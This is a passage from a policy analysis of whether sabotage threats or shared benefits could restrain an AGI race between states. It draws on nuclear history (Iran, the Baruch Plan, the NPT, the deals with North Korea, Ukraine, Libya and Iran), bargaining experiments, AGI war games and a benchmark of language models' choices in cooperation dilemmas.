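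### Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. Both wanted to destroy Iran's ability to make material for a bomb. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, attacked an American base in Qatar. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's declared enrichment plants.

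Early American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years. The shortest now look too short, at least for enrichment. *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026) reports that a year after the strikes, both Iran and the IAEA said Iran was not enriching uranium. But Iran is believed to have already had enough highly enriched uranium for as many as ten weapons, and outsiders don't know where all of it is now. If Iran can still reach that material, the delay could be much shorter than the damage to its plants suggests.

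The exception is a plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

Iran and the United States were at war again in 2026. In June they signed a memorandum meant to end the fighting, under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium while inspectors supervised. By mid-November inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that inspectors had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for about 18 months, and that since February they had been able to inspect only the Bushehr power station.

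Iran, Russia and China said that full inspections could resume only with credible guarantees against further attacks. Iran also complained that nobody had assured it that attackers would not use what inspectors learned. The four Western governments demanding access replied that a country cannot suspend its safeguards obligations on its own. Iran may be using the danger as an excuse, but its complaint is a clear example of the missing assurance that Pauly describes. It also poses a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want states to accept inspections while their rivals stay ready to sabotage them. A country that has just been bombed may suspect inspectors of helping to plan the next attack. Large AI data centres are easier to find than centrifuges, so inspectors would reveal less about where to strike, though they might still reveal which buildings mattered most.

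It is too early to know whether the strikes made Iran more determined to build a bomb. Iraq's response to Osirak stayed largely hidden for ten years.

### When states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, one of the editors of the RAND collection, examine every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They find that states are more likely to attack when they think the other country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise become aggressive. They find no evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks.

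This supports MAIM in one respect, since it suggests that a sufficiently frightened state will accept heavy losses to stop a rival. But no target in the data had nuclear weapons, so we can infer little from the finding about retaliation by a country that does. Fear of the consequences also seems to have helped prevent some attacks. Fuhrmann's later account attributes American restraint toward China and North Korea partly to the expected military consequences, and quotes an Indian official's fear of international condemnation as one reason India didn't bomb Pakistan.

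In a 2012 summary of their research, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps add that attackers and targets have usually fought each other before, and that authoritarian states are more likely to be targets. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a war with it, though they didn't rule one out. Israel and Iran attacked each other directly in 2024, so the June 2025 strikes on Iran fit the pattern of earlier fighting better than the forecast. The United States and China last fought each other in the Korean War, and their relationship today is closer to the cases in which states considered an attack and decided against it.

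### Whether a threat alone has worked

MAIM is supposed to work without any attack, so the most relevant cases would be governments that gave up a nuclear programme because they expected someone to destroy it. These are hard to find. Fuhrmann lists several attacks that governments considered but never carried out:

| Attack considered | When | What became of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| United States on China | 1963–64 | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
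| Egypt on Israel | 1967 | Israel kept its reactor and built an arsenal |
| Soviet Union on South Africa | 1970s | South Africa built several bombs and later dismantled them |
| India on Pakistan | 1982–87 | Pakistan tested bombs in 1998 |
| United States on North Korea | 1994 | North Korea froze part of its programme under a deal, then tested a bomb in 2006 |

The danger of attack alone doesn't seem to have ended any of these programmes. North Korea paused its programme, but the United States had also offered it benefits.

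Many of these plans were secret, though, and a secret plan cannot deter anyone, so the list is not a fair test. In September 1964 an American official suggested hinting publicly at an attack on China. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China prepare, frighten other countries and give Beijing an excuse for building the bomb. MAIM would require governments to make the kind of declaration he advised against.

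Successful deterrence also leaves few traces. Suppose 20 governments consider building nuclear weapons, and 12 drop the idea because they fear an attack. The other eight start programmes, and rivals bomb three of them. A historian who studies only the eight known programmes will conclude that threats never work, even though they worked 12 times out of 20. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit threats whenever a country holds back. Many countries that could have built a bomb never did, but most had other reasons, such as the cost, a treaty or an ally's protection, and leaders rarely admit that a threat changed their minds.

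Iran before 2025 may be the best example of threats partly working. American and Israeli leaders had openly threatened it for years. It never built a bomb, but it became the only country without a weapons programme to enrich uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Fear of an attack may have kept Iran from taking the last step, or Iran may have wanted only the option of building a bomb. It kept getting closer to being able to build one, and Israel and the United States eventually attacked. An AI developer facing a similar threat might stop just short of an intelligence recursion and keep everything it needed to start one quickly.

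### Targets that can hit back

The main limitation of this record is that most targets were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, and neither could bomb the other's data centres with nearly as much confidence as Israel had when it bombed Osirak.

Nearly all proposed attacks on the nuclear programmes of states that already had the bomb were never carried out. Some Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Libya looked for help to bomb Israel's reactor in 1981. The exception was in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles that landed far from their target.

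The Soviet threat against China in 1969 is probably the closest case to MAIM. The two countries were fighting along their border, and Moscow threatened China's nuclear sites five years after the first Chinese test. Burr and Richelson consider it an open question whether the Soviets meant it. China agreed to border talks that autumn, but it kept its weapons and built more. If the threat had any effect, it helped win a small concession that China could easily reverse. MAIM would require a country much stronger than China was in 1969 to give up something it might value far more.

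The attackers were also in a different position, because the United States in 1964 and Israel in 1981 already had the weapon they wanted to deny their rival. A state that is behind in the AI race might gain more from a delay of a year or two than Israel did, because it could use the time to catch up. This makes an attack more tempting, but it also gives the victim good reason to see the attack as a move in the race and respond in kind.

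## The record of trading benefits for nuclear restraint

Governments have also offered technology, fuel, money or promises of security in exchange for nuclear restraint. Most of these offers went to countries much weaker than the ones making them, but the first went to the Soviet Union.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials seriously considered giving them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan that a group including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote that March. An international authority would own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself, while countries could still run power stations on fuel it supplied. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed.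 The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch made the plan much tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly even atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to block it. The Soviet Union would first have to reveal its uranium resources. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable to Australia's prime minister, quotes Baruch's offer in return. The United States would stop making bombs, but only once the controls were working and the punishments were in place.

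Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, saw that the Soviets' only bargaining leverage was American ignorance of their scientific progress and uranium supplies. Baruch wanted them to disclose both before Washington decided whether to continue negotiating.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months, each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Each side asked the other to give up its main advantage first.

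Moscow probably would have refused a fairer plan too. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and he didn't want foreign inspectors in the country. In November 1946 he did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* warns against reading this as a sign that he wanted an agreement. He had an incentive to appear cooperative while denying the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin believed Truman would never give up his.

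The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan. According to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, the official Soviet objection was that the plan didn't prohibit the bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a deal might have been easier if the two countries had been equally strong, since each could then have given up something similar. This is mildly encouraging for the United States and China, which are closer in AI than the superpowers were in atomic weapons in 1946. However, Zaidi and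 Dafoe also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest bargain in 1953. Under his Atoms for Peace programme, countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology, and a new agency would check that they used it peacefully. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) traces the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to this programme.

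The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 extended the bargain to most of the world. According to Stafford and Trager, the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Other governments objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it. Several of them could probably have built one within a few years. The superpowers therefore added a duty to share peaceful nuclear technology and a promise to work toward eliminating their own arsenals.

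In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers promised to share civilian nuclear technology with other states and to pursue disarmament. They have largely kept the first promise but not the second. Suppliers can cut off a country that IAEA inspectors catch cheating, but nobody can force the nuclear powers to disarm.

Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. They credit this partly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and think civilian aid helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to join it. The political scientist Dane Swango doubts that the treaty traded aid for restraint, because the United States helped some countries that hadn't signed and felt no obligation to help all those that had. Stafford and Trager reply that the offer of aid still mattered to the governments it was meant to persuade. Alliances probably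 also contributed a good deal to nuclear restraint.

### How sharing technology can hold a deal together

Stafford and Trager's model shows why such a bargain might last. Two states accumulate AI discoveries, and at some unknown point one will be transformative. In each round a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. Under the deal, the state that is behind does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either state cheats, both return to racing permanently.

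Cash would let the gap grow. Eventually the recipient would be too far behind to compete, and the leader could stop paying. The recipient can see this coming, so it may refuse the money and race while it still has a chance. Shared technology keeps it close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. (Under some other assumptions in the model, only cash works.)

In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a deal is possible only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the other state would rather race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader would rather share nothing. Lowering the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 makes a deal impossible at any lead, because the leader is no longer worried enough to share. So if both states expected the winner to be generous, which would make defeat less painful, the leader might have less reason to share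 technology during the race.

In some versions of the model, the deal can hold without inspections. Even if the leading state cannot tell whether the other state is doing secret research, that research may not be worthwhile if accidents would do serious harm or transformative AI is a long way off.

In the model, the game ends when one state builds transformative AI, and neither state can attack the other before then. The leader keeps the last discovery, and the other state accepts a permanent loss in return for the benefits it received earlier. The model therefore shows how sharing might prevent a race, but not how it would reassure a government that expects the winner to dominate it. The NPT didn't have to solve that problem, because the superpowers already had nuclear weapons.

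### Whether civilian aid spreads the bomb

Peaceful nuclear technology can also help a country build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Nautilus Institute's *Policy Forum 10-055* describes how the Soviet Union's version of Atoms for Peace trained several hundred North Koreans and gave North Korea a research reactor at Yongbyon. By the 1970s North Korea could start a nuclear programme without outside help.

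Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Aid trains scientists and makes a bomb cheaper, so a country that later feels threatened is more tempted to build one. Brown and Kaplow reached a similar conclusion in 2014 about technical help from the IAEA. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* reports a robust debate about whether the whole system has done more harm than good.

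A government that already wants the option of a bomb has more reason to ask for a reactor, so some of the ambitions blamed on aid may have come before it. Fuhrmann also found that joining the NPT makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Gibbons found in 2020 that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some countries to join the treaty, especially after India's test, when most major suppliers began to insist on membership. Aid also helps countries prevent accidents and protect their nuclear fuel from thieves.

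Nuclear aid is probably riskier when it comes without inspections or a binding promise. For AI, the closest equivalents to nuclear training are computing power and knowledge of how to train models. These may be even harder to restrict to peaceful use because civilian and military AI are so alike.

### North Korea's reactors and fuel oil

In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear site, but made a deal instead. Under the *Agreed Framework* (1994), North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme within a month, let inspectors monitor the freeze, and eventually dismantle the programme's plants. In return it would get two modern power reactors by about 2003, 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime, better trade and diplomatic relations, and formal assurances against American nuclear attack. North Korea would have to open its past nuclear work to full inspection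 after the reactors were partly built but before their key nuclear parts arrived.

The freeze held for eight years, but the benefits were less reliable because KEDO, the international consortium supplying them, was short of money. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Jones 1999), testimony from Congress's audit office, reports that oil shipments were irregular for the first three years. By July 1999 North Korea had received 1.9 million tons of the roughly 2 million due by then. Because deliveries were uncertain, it hoarded about 110,000 tons in tanks and open pits, which inspectors didn't monitor. Late deliveries therefore made it harder to check that North Korea was using the oil properly. American officials thought perhaps 5% had gone to unauthorised uses.

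KEDO's finances depended partly on American domestic politics. The U.S. *Senate Hearing 105-652* records that the consortium was $47 million in debt and behind on its deliveries. In October 1998 Congress came close to withholding $35 million for oil. Cirincione and Wolfsthal (1998), in *Breach of Contract in Korea*, criticise senators for tying the money to North Korea's missile exports, which the deal had never covered. Congress then approved the full amount, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block*. These were small sums for the United States, especially since South Korea and Japan had agreed to pay for most of the $4.6 billion reactor project.

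The reactors fell much further behind than the oil. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* reports that KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002 and that no reactor was likely to run before 2008. The deal was already close to collapse when the concrete was poured. American intelligence had found that North Korea was seeking equipment to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. In October, American officials said the North Koreans had admitted it. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November, North Korea announced in December that it would restart its frozen plants, and by the end of the year the inspectors had left.

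Each government blamed the other. President George W. Bush said that the United States had honoured the agreement and North Korea had not, as Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* records. North Korea said that Washington had abandoned its last commitment by stopping the oil deliveries. Pollack, in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*, concludes that both had abandoned the agreement by the end of 2002. North Korea's secret enrichment work was a serious breach, but some American officials also wanted the agreement to fail. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later called the intelligence about the enrichment work "the hammer I had been looking for".

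Cutting off the benefits was the main way to enforce the deal, and it worked badly. The Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point* estimates that in October 2002 North Korea had at most a few kilograms of plutonium and an enrichment programme that had barely begun. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates that it had no nuclear weapons in 2000, enough material for four to six by 2008, and enough for about 45 by 2020. Once the oil stopped, North Korea had much less reason to keep the larger plutonium programme frozen, though one could argue that rewarding a government caught cheating would have invited more cheating.

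### Ukraine and Libya

When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. According to *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, Ukraine received material help and security promises for giving it up. The United States paid to destroy missiles, silos and bombers, and Russia agreed to supply reactor fuel to replace the uranium in the warheads. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

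Russia broke that promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine had wanted security guarantees, which would have committed others to fight for it, but Washington would give only "assurances". The memorandum committed the United States and Britain to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The United States later gave Ukraine well over $100 billion in military and financial aid, but the memorandum did not require this.

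CISAC doubts that Ukraine could have kept a working arsenal. The warheads wouldn't have lasted long, most of the facilities to maintain them were in Russia, and Ukrainian officials concluded that they couldn't afford replacements. Trying to keep them might also have provoked a Russian attack in the 1990s. Ukraine's bargain may therefore have been reasonable given its options. Other governments can still conclude that a security promise is worth little if the state most likely to break it can block the response.

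Libya's deal was vaguer. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's chemical weapons and its small nuclear programme, and American aircraft soon flew out uranium enrichment equipment. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. When Gaddafi threatened to crush an uprising in 2011, NATO countries bombed his forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October.

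The West had never promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people, so the bombing didn't clearly breach the agreement. Libya had also been a long way from having a bomb, and might not have had one by 2011 even if it had kept its program. But leaders elsewhere noticed what had happened to him. North Korea said at the time that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade, and it reacted angrily when Bolton proposed Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018.

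### The 2015 deal with Iran

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six major powers had more detailed terms than the earlier deals. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. These steps lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken these steps, the other side lifted many of its sanctions on Iran.

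In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Trump complained that the deal's limits would expire and didn't cover missiles. The deal wasn't a treaty, and most Republicans in Congress had opposed it, so he risked little politically by leaving. The European governments stayed, but many of their companies left Iran to avoid American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

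The mechanism for automatically restoring UN sanctions applied only to Iran, and Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. Iran had no similar mechanism to use against the United States and could respond only by resuming nuclear work. That pressured Washington but also brought Iran closer to the bombing that began in June 2025.

### What made deals last

| Deal | Could the weaker side resume? | When were the main benefits due? | What happened |
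|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | Often, if it had civilian plants | Continuously | Still in force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| North Korea, 1994 | Within weeks | Oil every year, reactors after about nine years | Collapsed in 2002 |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Hardly at all | Money and fuel early, security indefinitely | Russia attacked in 2014 |
| Libya, 2003 | Only by starting again | Mostly within three years | NATO countries bombed its forces in 2011 |
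| Iran, 2015 | Within months | Sanctions relief from 2016 | The United States left in 2018 |

A concession that can be reversed protects the country making it but does not necessarily make the agreement last. Countries that could restart their nuclear programmes had some way to respond when the other side broke its word, while Ukraine and Libya had almost none. But the ability to restart also made the deals with North Korea and Iran easy to undo, and both countries ended up with more dangerous programmes than they had when the deals failed.

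The benefits due soonest were the most likely to arrive. North Korea received most of the oil it was promised, but never received a reactor. A share of AGI's profits looks more like the reactors, because it would arrive years after the recipient began holding back. Providing something useful every year would help, if legislators couldn't threaten to withhold it.

Changes of government did a lot of damage to these deals. Bush inherited the deal with North Korea, and Trump inherited the deal with Iran. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who signed the Budapest Memorandum, had been out of office for 14 years when Russia seized Crimea. If each new American administration had an 80% chance of keeping an inherited deal (an invented figure), the deal would have about a 51% chance of surviving three changes of administration. A formal treaty might improve the odds, although the United States left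 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The NPT may have lasted partly because it has so many members that no single government can end it by leaving.

Threats may have helped to persuade some governments to negotiate. North Korea made its deal soon after the United States considered an attack, and Libya made its deal in the year of the Iraq war. But Libya had been trying to end its isolation since the 1990s, and economic pressure probably mattered to Iran at least as much as the danger of war. Threats were much less helpful once a deal existed. In the Agreed Framework, the United States had promised North Korea assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. But in January 2002 Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", and a leaked review listed it as a country against which the United States should be prepared to use nuclear weapons.

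Near-equals have made nuclear deals too, but they have mostly traded restraint for restraint. Stafford and Trager note that the START I treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to about 6,000 deployed warheads each. Neither had to accept the other's lasting superiority in return for a payment. China would have to accept lasting American superiority if it gave up its AGI project for a share of American profits. It would be much better able than Libya or Ukraine to respond if the Americans cheated, but only while it remained a near-equal.

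## Laboratory experiments and crisis simulations

In a laboratory, researchers can put many people in the same situation and change one thing, such as whether they can punish a partner who treats them badly. Historical cases can't be repeated this way, so nobody can observe what would have happened if Israel had not bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, or if North Korea had received the reactors it was promised in 1994 on time. But the players in laboratory experiments are mostly students competing for small sums.

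### Rewards, punishments and both together

In *The Carrot or the Stick*, Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2002) compared promises and threats in a very simple game. A proposer decided how to divide $2.40 with a responder and never played with that person again. In some versions, the responder could then pay to raise the proposer's earnings, to lower them, or to do either. The chance of a reward had little effect by itself, and the risk of punishment had some. Proposers cooperated far more when responders had both options.

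This is the most direct experimental support for combining promises with threats, but the roles differ from those in an AGI race. One person could both reward and punish, whereas in most of the arrangements described so far, the leader would promise benefits and its rivals would threaten sabotage. The result fits Chips for Peace better, since the same alliance would provide the benefits and expel members that broke the rules.

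The power to punish can also make people offer smaller rewards. In an experiment by Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson, one player sent another a wage and hoped for cooperation in return. Players who could also punish sent lower wages, and their partners cooperated less because they had received less trust. Punishment worked best when it was strong and the punisher had publicly committed to it. Without that commitment, even fairly strong punishment did not increase cooperation. This supports the declared escalation ladders that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend over secret plans for sabotage. It also suggests that a government confident in its threats might offer its rivals too little.

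*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results from 76 papers. Most came from games in which each member of a small group decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards raised it by 0.51, a difference that could be due to chance. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person facing punishment cooperates more than about 76% of people who face no incentive. For rewards the figure is about 70%. The reward estimate is less certain because only 33 of the results concerned rewards.

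The effects vary widely around these averages. In one punishment experiment with 16 groups around the world, the effect was 1.36 standard deviations in the American group and 1.23 in the Chinese one, but only 0.39 in the Russian one and about zero in Oman. Punishment also worked better when the same people kept playing together, which is mildly encouraging for states that must deal with each other for decades. But Balliet and colleagues left out bargaining games and any condition that combined rewards with punishments, so their results can't confirm what Andreoni and colleagues found.

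Even if rewards and punishment work equally well, punishment is more wasteful. In many of these games, a player pays $1 to reduce someone else's earnings by $3, so the two lose $4 between them. If $1 spent on a reward gave the other player $3, the two would gain $2 between them. Discover's *Carrots trump sticks for fostering cooperation* describes an experiment by David Rand in which both methods increased cooperation, but groups earned much more with rewards. The waste matters less if a threat works and nobody has to carry it out.

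### When a longer future makes fighting more likely

None of these games includes the shift in power that causes the problem in Powell's model. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tested that problem with 72 students. In each round, player A offered player B part of a dollar. If B refused, which stood for fighting, both paid 20 cents and a computer held a lottery. The winner got the whole dollar in that round and every later one. A had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on. B therefore had to choose between fighting in the first round, with a 70% chance of winning, and bargaining later, when that chance would have fallen to 30%.

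Half the students played a version in which each round had a 30% chance of leading to another, and the other half played one with a 70% chance. In the 30% version, A can avoid a fight by offering 73 cents in the first round. In the 70% version, no first offer is enough to avoid one. Refusing is worth about $2.13 to B on average, while accepting even the whole first dollar is worth only about $1.56, because A will offer so little afterward.

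Once the players had some experience, B refused 51% of first offers in the short version and 63% in the long one. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. When the offer was at least half the dollar, B refused 45% in the short version and 61% in the long one. This gap was wider, and the evidence for it was stronger.

The 51% refusal rate is surprising because the theory predicts no refusals in the short version. One likely reason is that A offered 63 cents on average instead of 73. The players had passed a quiz on the rules, and their offers had risen from 56 cents as they gained practice. A state leading the race to AGI might also offer too little at first and may not get a second try.

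McBride and Skaperdas (2014) found a larger effect in a game without a shift in power. Two players could split 100 points in each round, but each had to spend 30 points on arms, leaving each with 20. Either could instead force a coin toss. That destroyed 30 points in the first round, but the winner then received all 100 points in every later round and no longer needed arms.

| Chance of another round | Average value of splitting | Average value of fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that stayed at peace |
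|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The 72 students mostly did what the payoffs favoured. Staying armed through a long peace was expensive, and a single fight ended that expense. Powell describes the same temptation to fight in a permanent standoff.

In the top row, splitting was worth four times as much as fighting, yet 27% of players chose to fight. Either player could start a fight, so about half the pairs had one. If more than two states could sabotage an AGI project, occasional bad decisions would matter even more.

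These results seem to contradict the RAND prisoner's dilemma model, in which countries cooperate more easily when many rounds remain. But a fight in either experiment settles the contest permanently, while players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have to keep facing each other. A government that expected one strike to end a rival's AGI programme would be in a situation closer to the students'. If it expected the rival to rebuild, a long future would give it much less reason to attack.

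Fighting also costs a fixed amount in both experiments. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on McBride and Skaperdas's work, argues that cooperation is more likely if arming makes conflict more destructive. That assumption describes nuclear powers better than a fixed cost does, which is a reason not to read the 63% and 66% as forecasts.

### War games about AGI

War games are more realistic than laboratory experiments but much less controlled. Players take the roles of officials or companies, receive news of an invented crisis, and decide what to do.

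*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, whose players formed a simulated US National Security Council. The players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it said represented AGI, and asked the government for support.

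Players who expected whoever got AGI first to gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even though these would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. The published takeaways don't mention an offer to share AGI's benefits.

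This suggests that fear of domination pushes officials toward confrontation, and fear of losing control pushes them toward a deal. But RAND didn't assign these beliefs at random, and a player who already distrusted China might have been more inclined both to expect a lasting advantage and to want a tough response. RAND could separate the effect of the belief from the effect of prior distrust by telling half the groups that the advantage would last and the other half that it would fade. China's actions were also part of the scenario, so the exercise couldn't show how a Chinese team would have answered a threat or a promise.

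*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion exercise, Robot Insurgency, in which players needed to know who was behind an attack before they could respond. If real officials were as careful, a government that suspected sabotage of a training run might investigate before retaliating. That would make covert sabotage less likely to start a war at once, but it might also tempt states to use sabotage more often.

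Intelligence Rising typically has four competing teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China as well as AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the companies usually end up racing. They tell governments that they care about safety, but often give it low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers have grown more concerned about this. MAIM's supporters expect this pattern, but it differs from the RAND finding that states seem more likely to attack to preserve their own monopoly.

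TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players' decision is evidence of how informed people may behave under pressure, but the higher odds of an invasion were an assumption made by the moderator.

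The rules or the moderator also affect how well sabotage works in a game. So although Abecassis never saw sabotage halt a project in the war games, the games are better evidence that players try sabotage than that it would fail in reality.

### Language models as players

Because human players are expensive and hard to schedule, some researchers have language models make the decisions. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 invented dilemmas based on AI risks. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. Across all the dilemmas, the models failed 39% of the time to choose the action best for the two sides together.

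Some of the dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, and others were stag hunts, where cooperating is best if the other side does too, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. The table gives the share of choices that were best for both sides.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
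| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

The chance of an arms agreement in these results depended mainly on which company's model the researchers used, so the results shouldn't be read as predictions about governments. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also cooperated less often in stag hunts, although a self-interested player has more reason to cooperate there. Newer models weren't reliably more cooperative. GPT-4o chose the better action in 79% of the prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 59% for the later GPT-5.2. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than all of these and may behave differently.

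Cobben and colleagues also changed the games to encourage better outcomes. These changes improved results by up to 31%, and adding a mediator helped most. The findings would matter directly if officials asked a model for advice in a crisis or let one negotiate for them.

How researchers set up a game can matter as much as the choice of model. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a simulated crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. In two runs where the players set their own aims, both sides avoided war, even after one received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers had expected escalation, based on earlier studies.

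NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) had an AI system play Russia against human players in an Arctic crisis. The humans had to work out whether a platform was civilian infrastructure, a commercial venture or a military encroachment, which is much like judging what a rival's data centre is for. After the game, participants helped assess whether the AI's moves fitted known Russian practice. This check is sensible for a familiar kind of crisis, but there is no record yet of how governments behave when a rival is about to build AGI.

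*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation*, a 2026 design by DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, is closer to the subject. Four AI companies compete for computing power, money and influence, and each is played by its own model, so Claude makes Anthropic's decisions and GPT makes OpenAI's. Such a game may reveal how models represent their developers, but models do not face the same stakes as companies that must satisfy shareholders or states that could lose cities.

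### From players to governments

Experiments are better at finding the direction of an effect than its size. A longer future increased fighting by 12 percentage points in Tingley's main comparison and by 39 in McBride and Skaperdas's. Both results support the theory that a longer future can make conflict more likely, but the gap between them shows how much the size of the effect depends on each experiment's rules. Neither number measures how likely the United States or China would be to attack.

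War games have too few runs to estimate probabilities, although Rich Girven describes RAND's exercises as a growing body of evidence about how people reason when technology outpaces their understanding. If players chose sabotage in two of six runs, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%, even if the runs were independent and the players typical of real officials. A better reason for playing, given in War on the Rocks, is to study human judgement where there is little or no real-world data, as with nuclear war.

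Secrecy is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Tingley's players knew the exact odds of every lottery and when those odds would change, while governments would have to guess both. Designers can hide information, as NSI did, but only for the few hours a game lasts, whereas an AGI programme could stay hidden for years.

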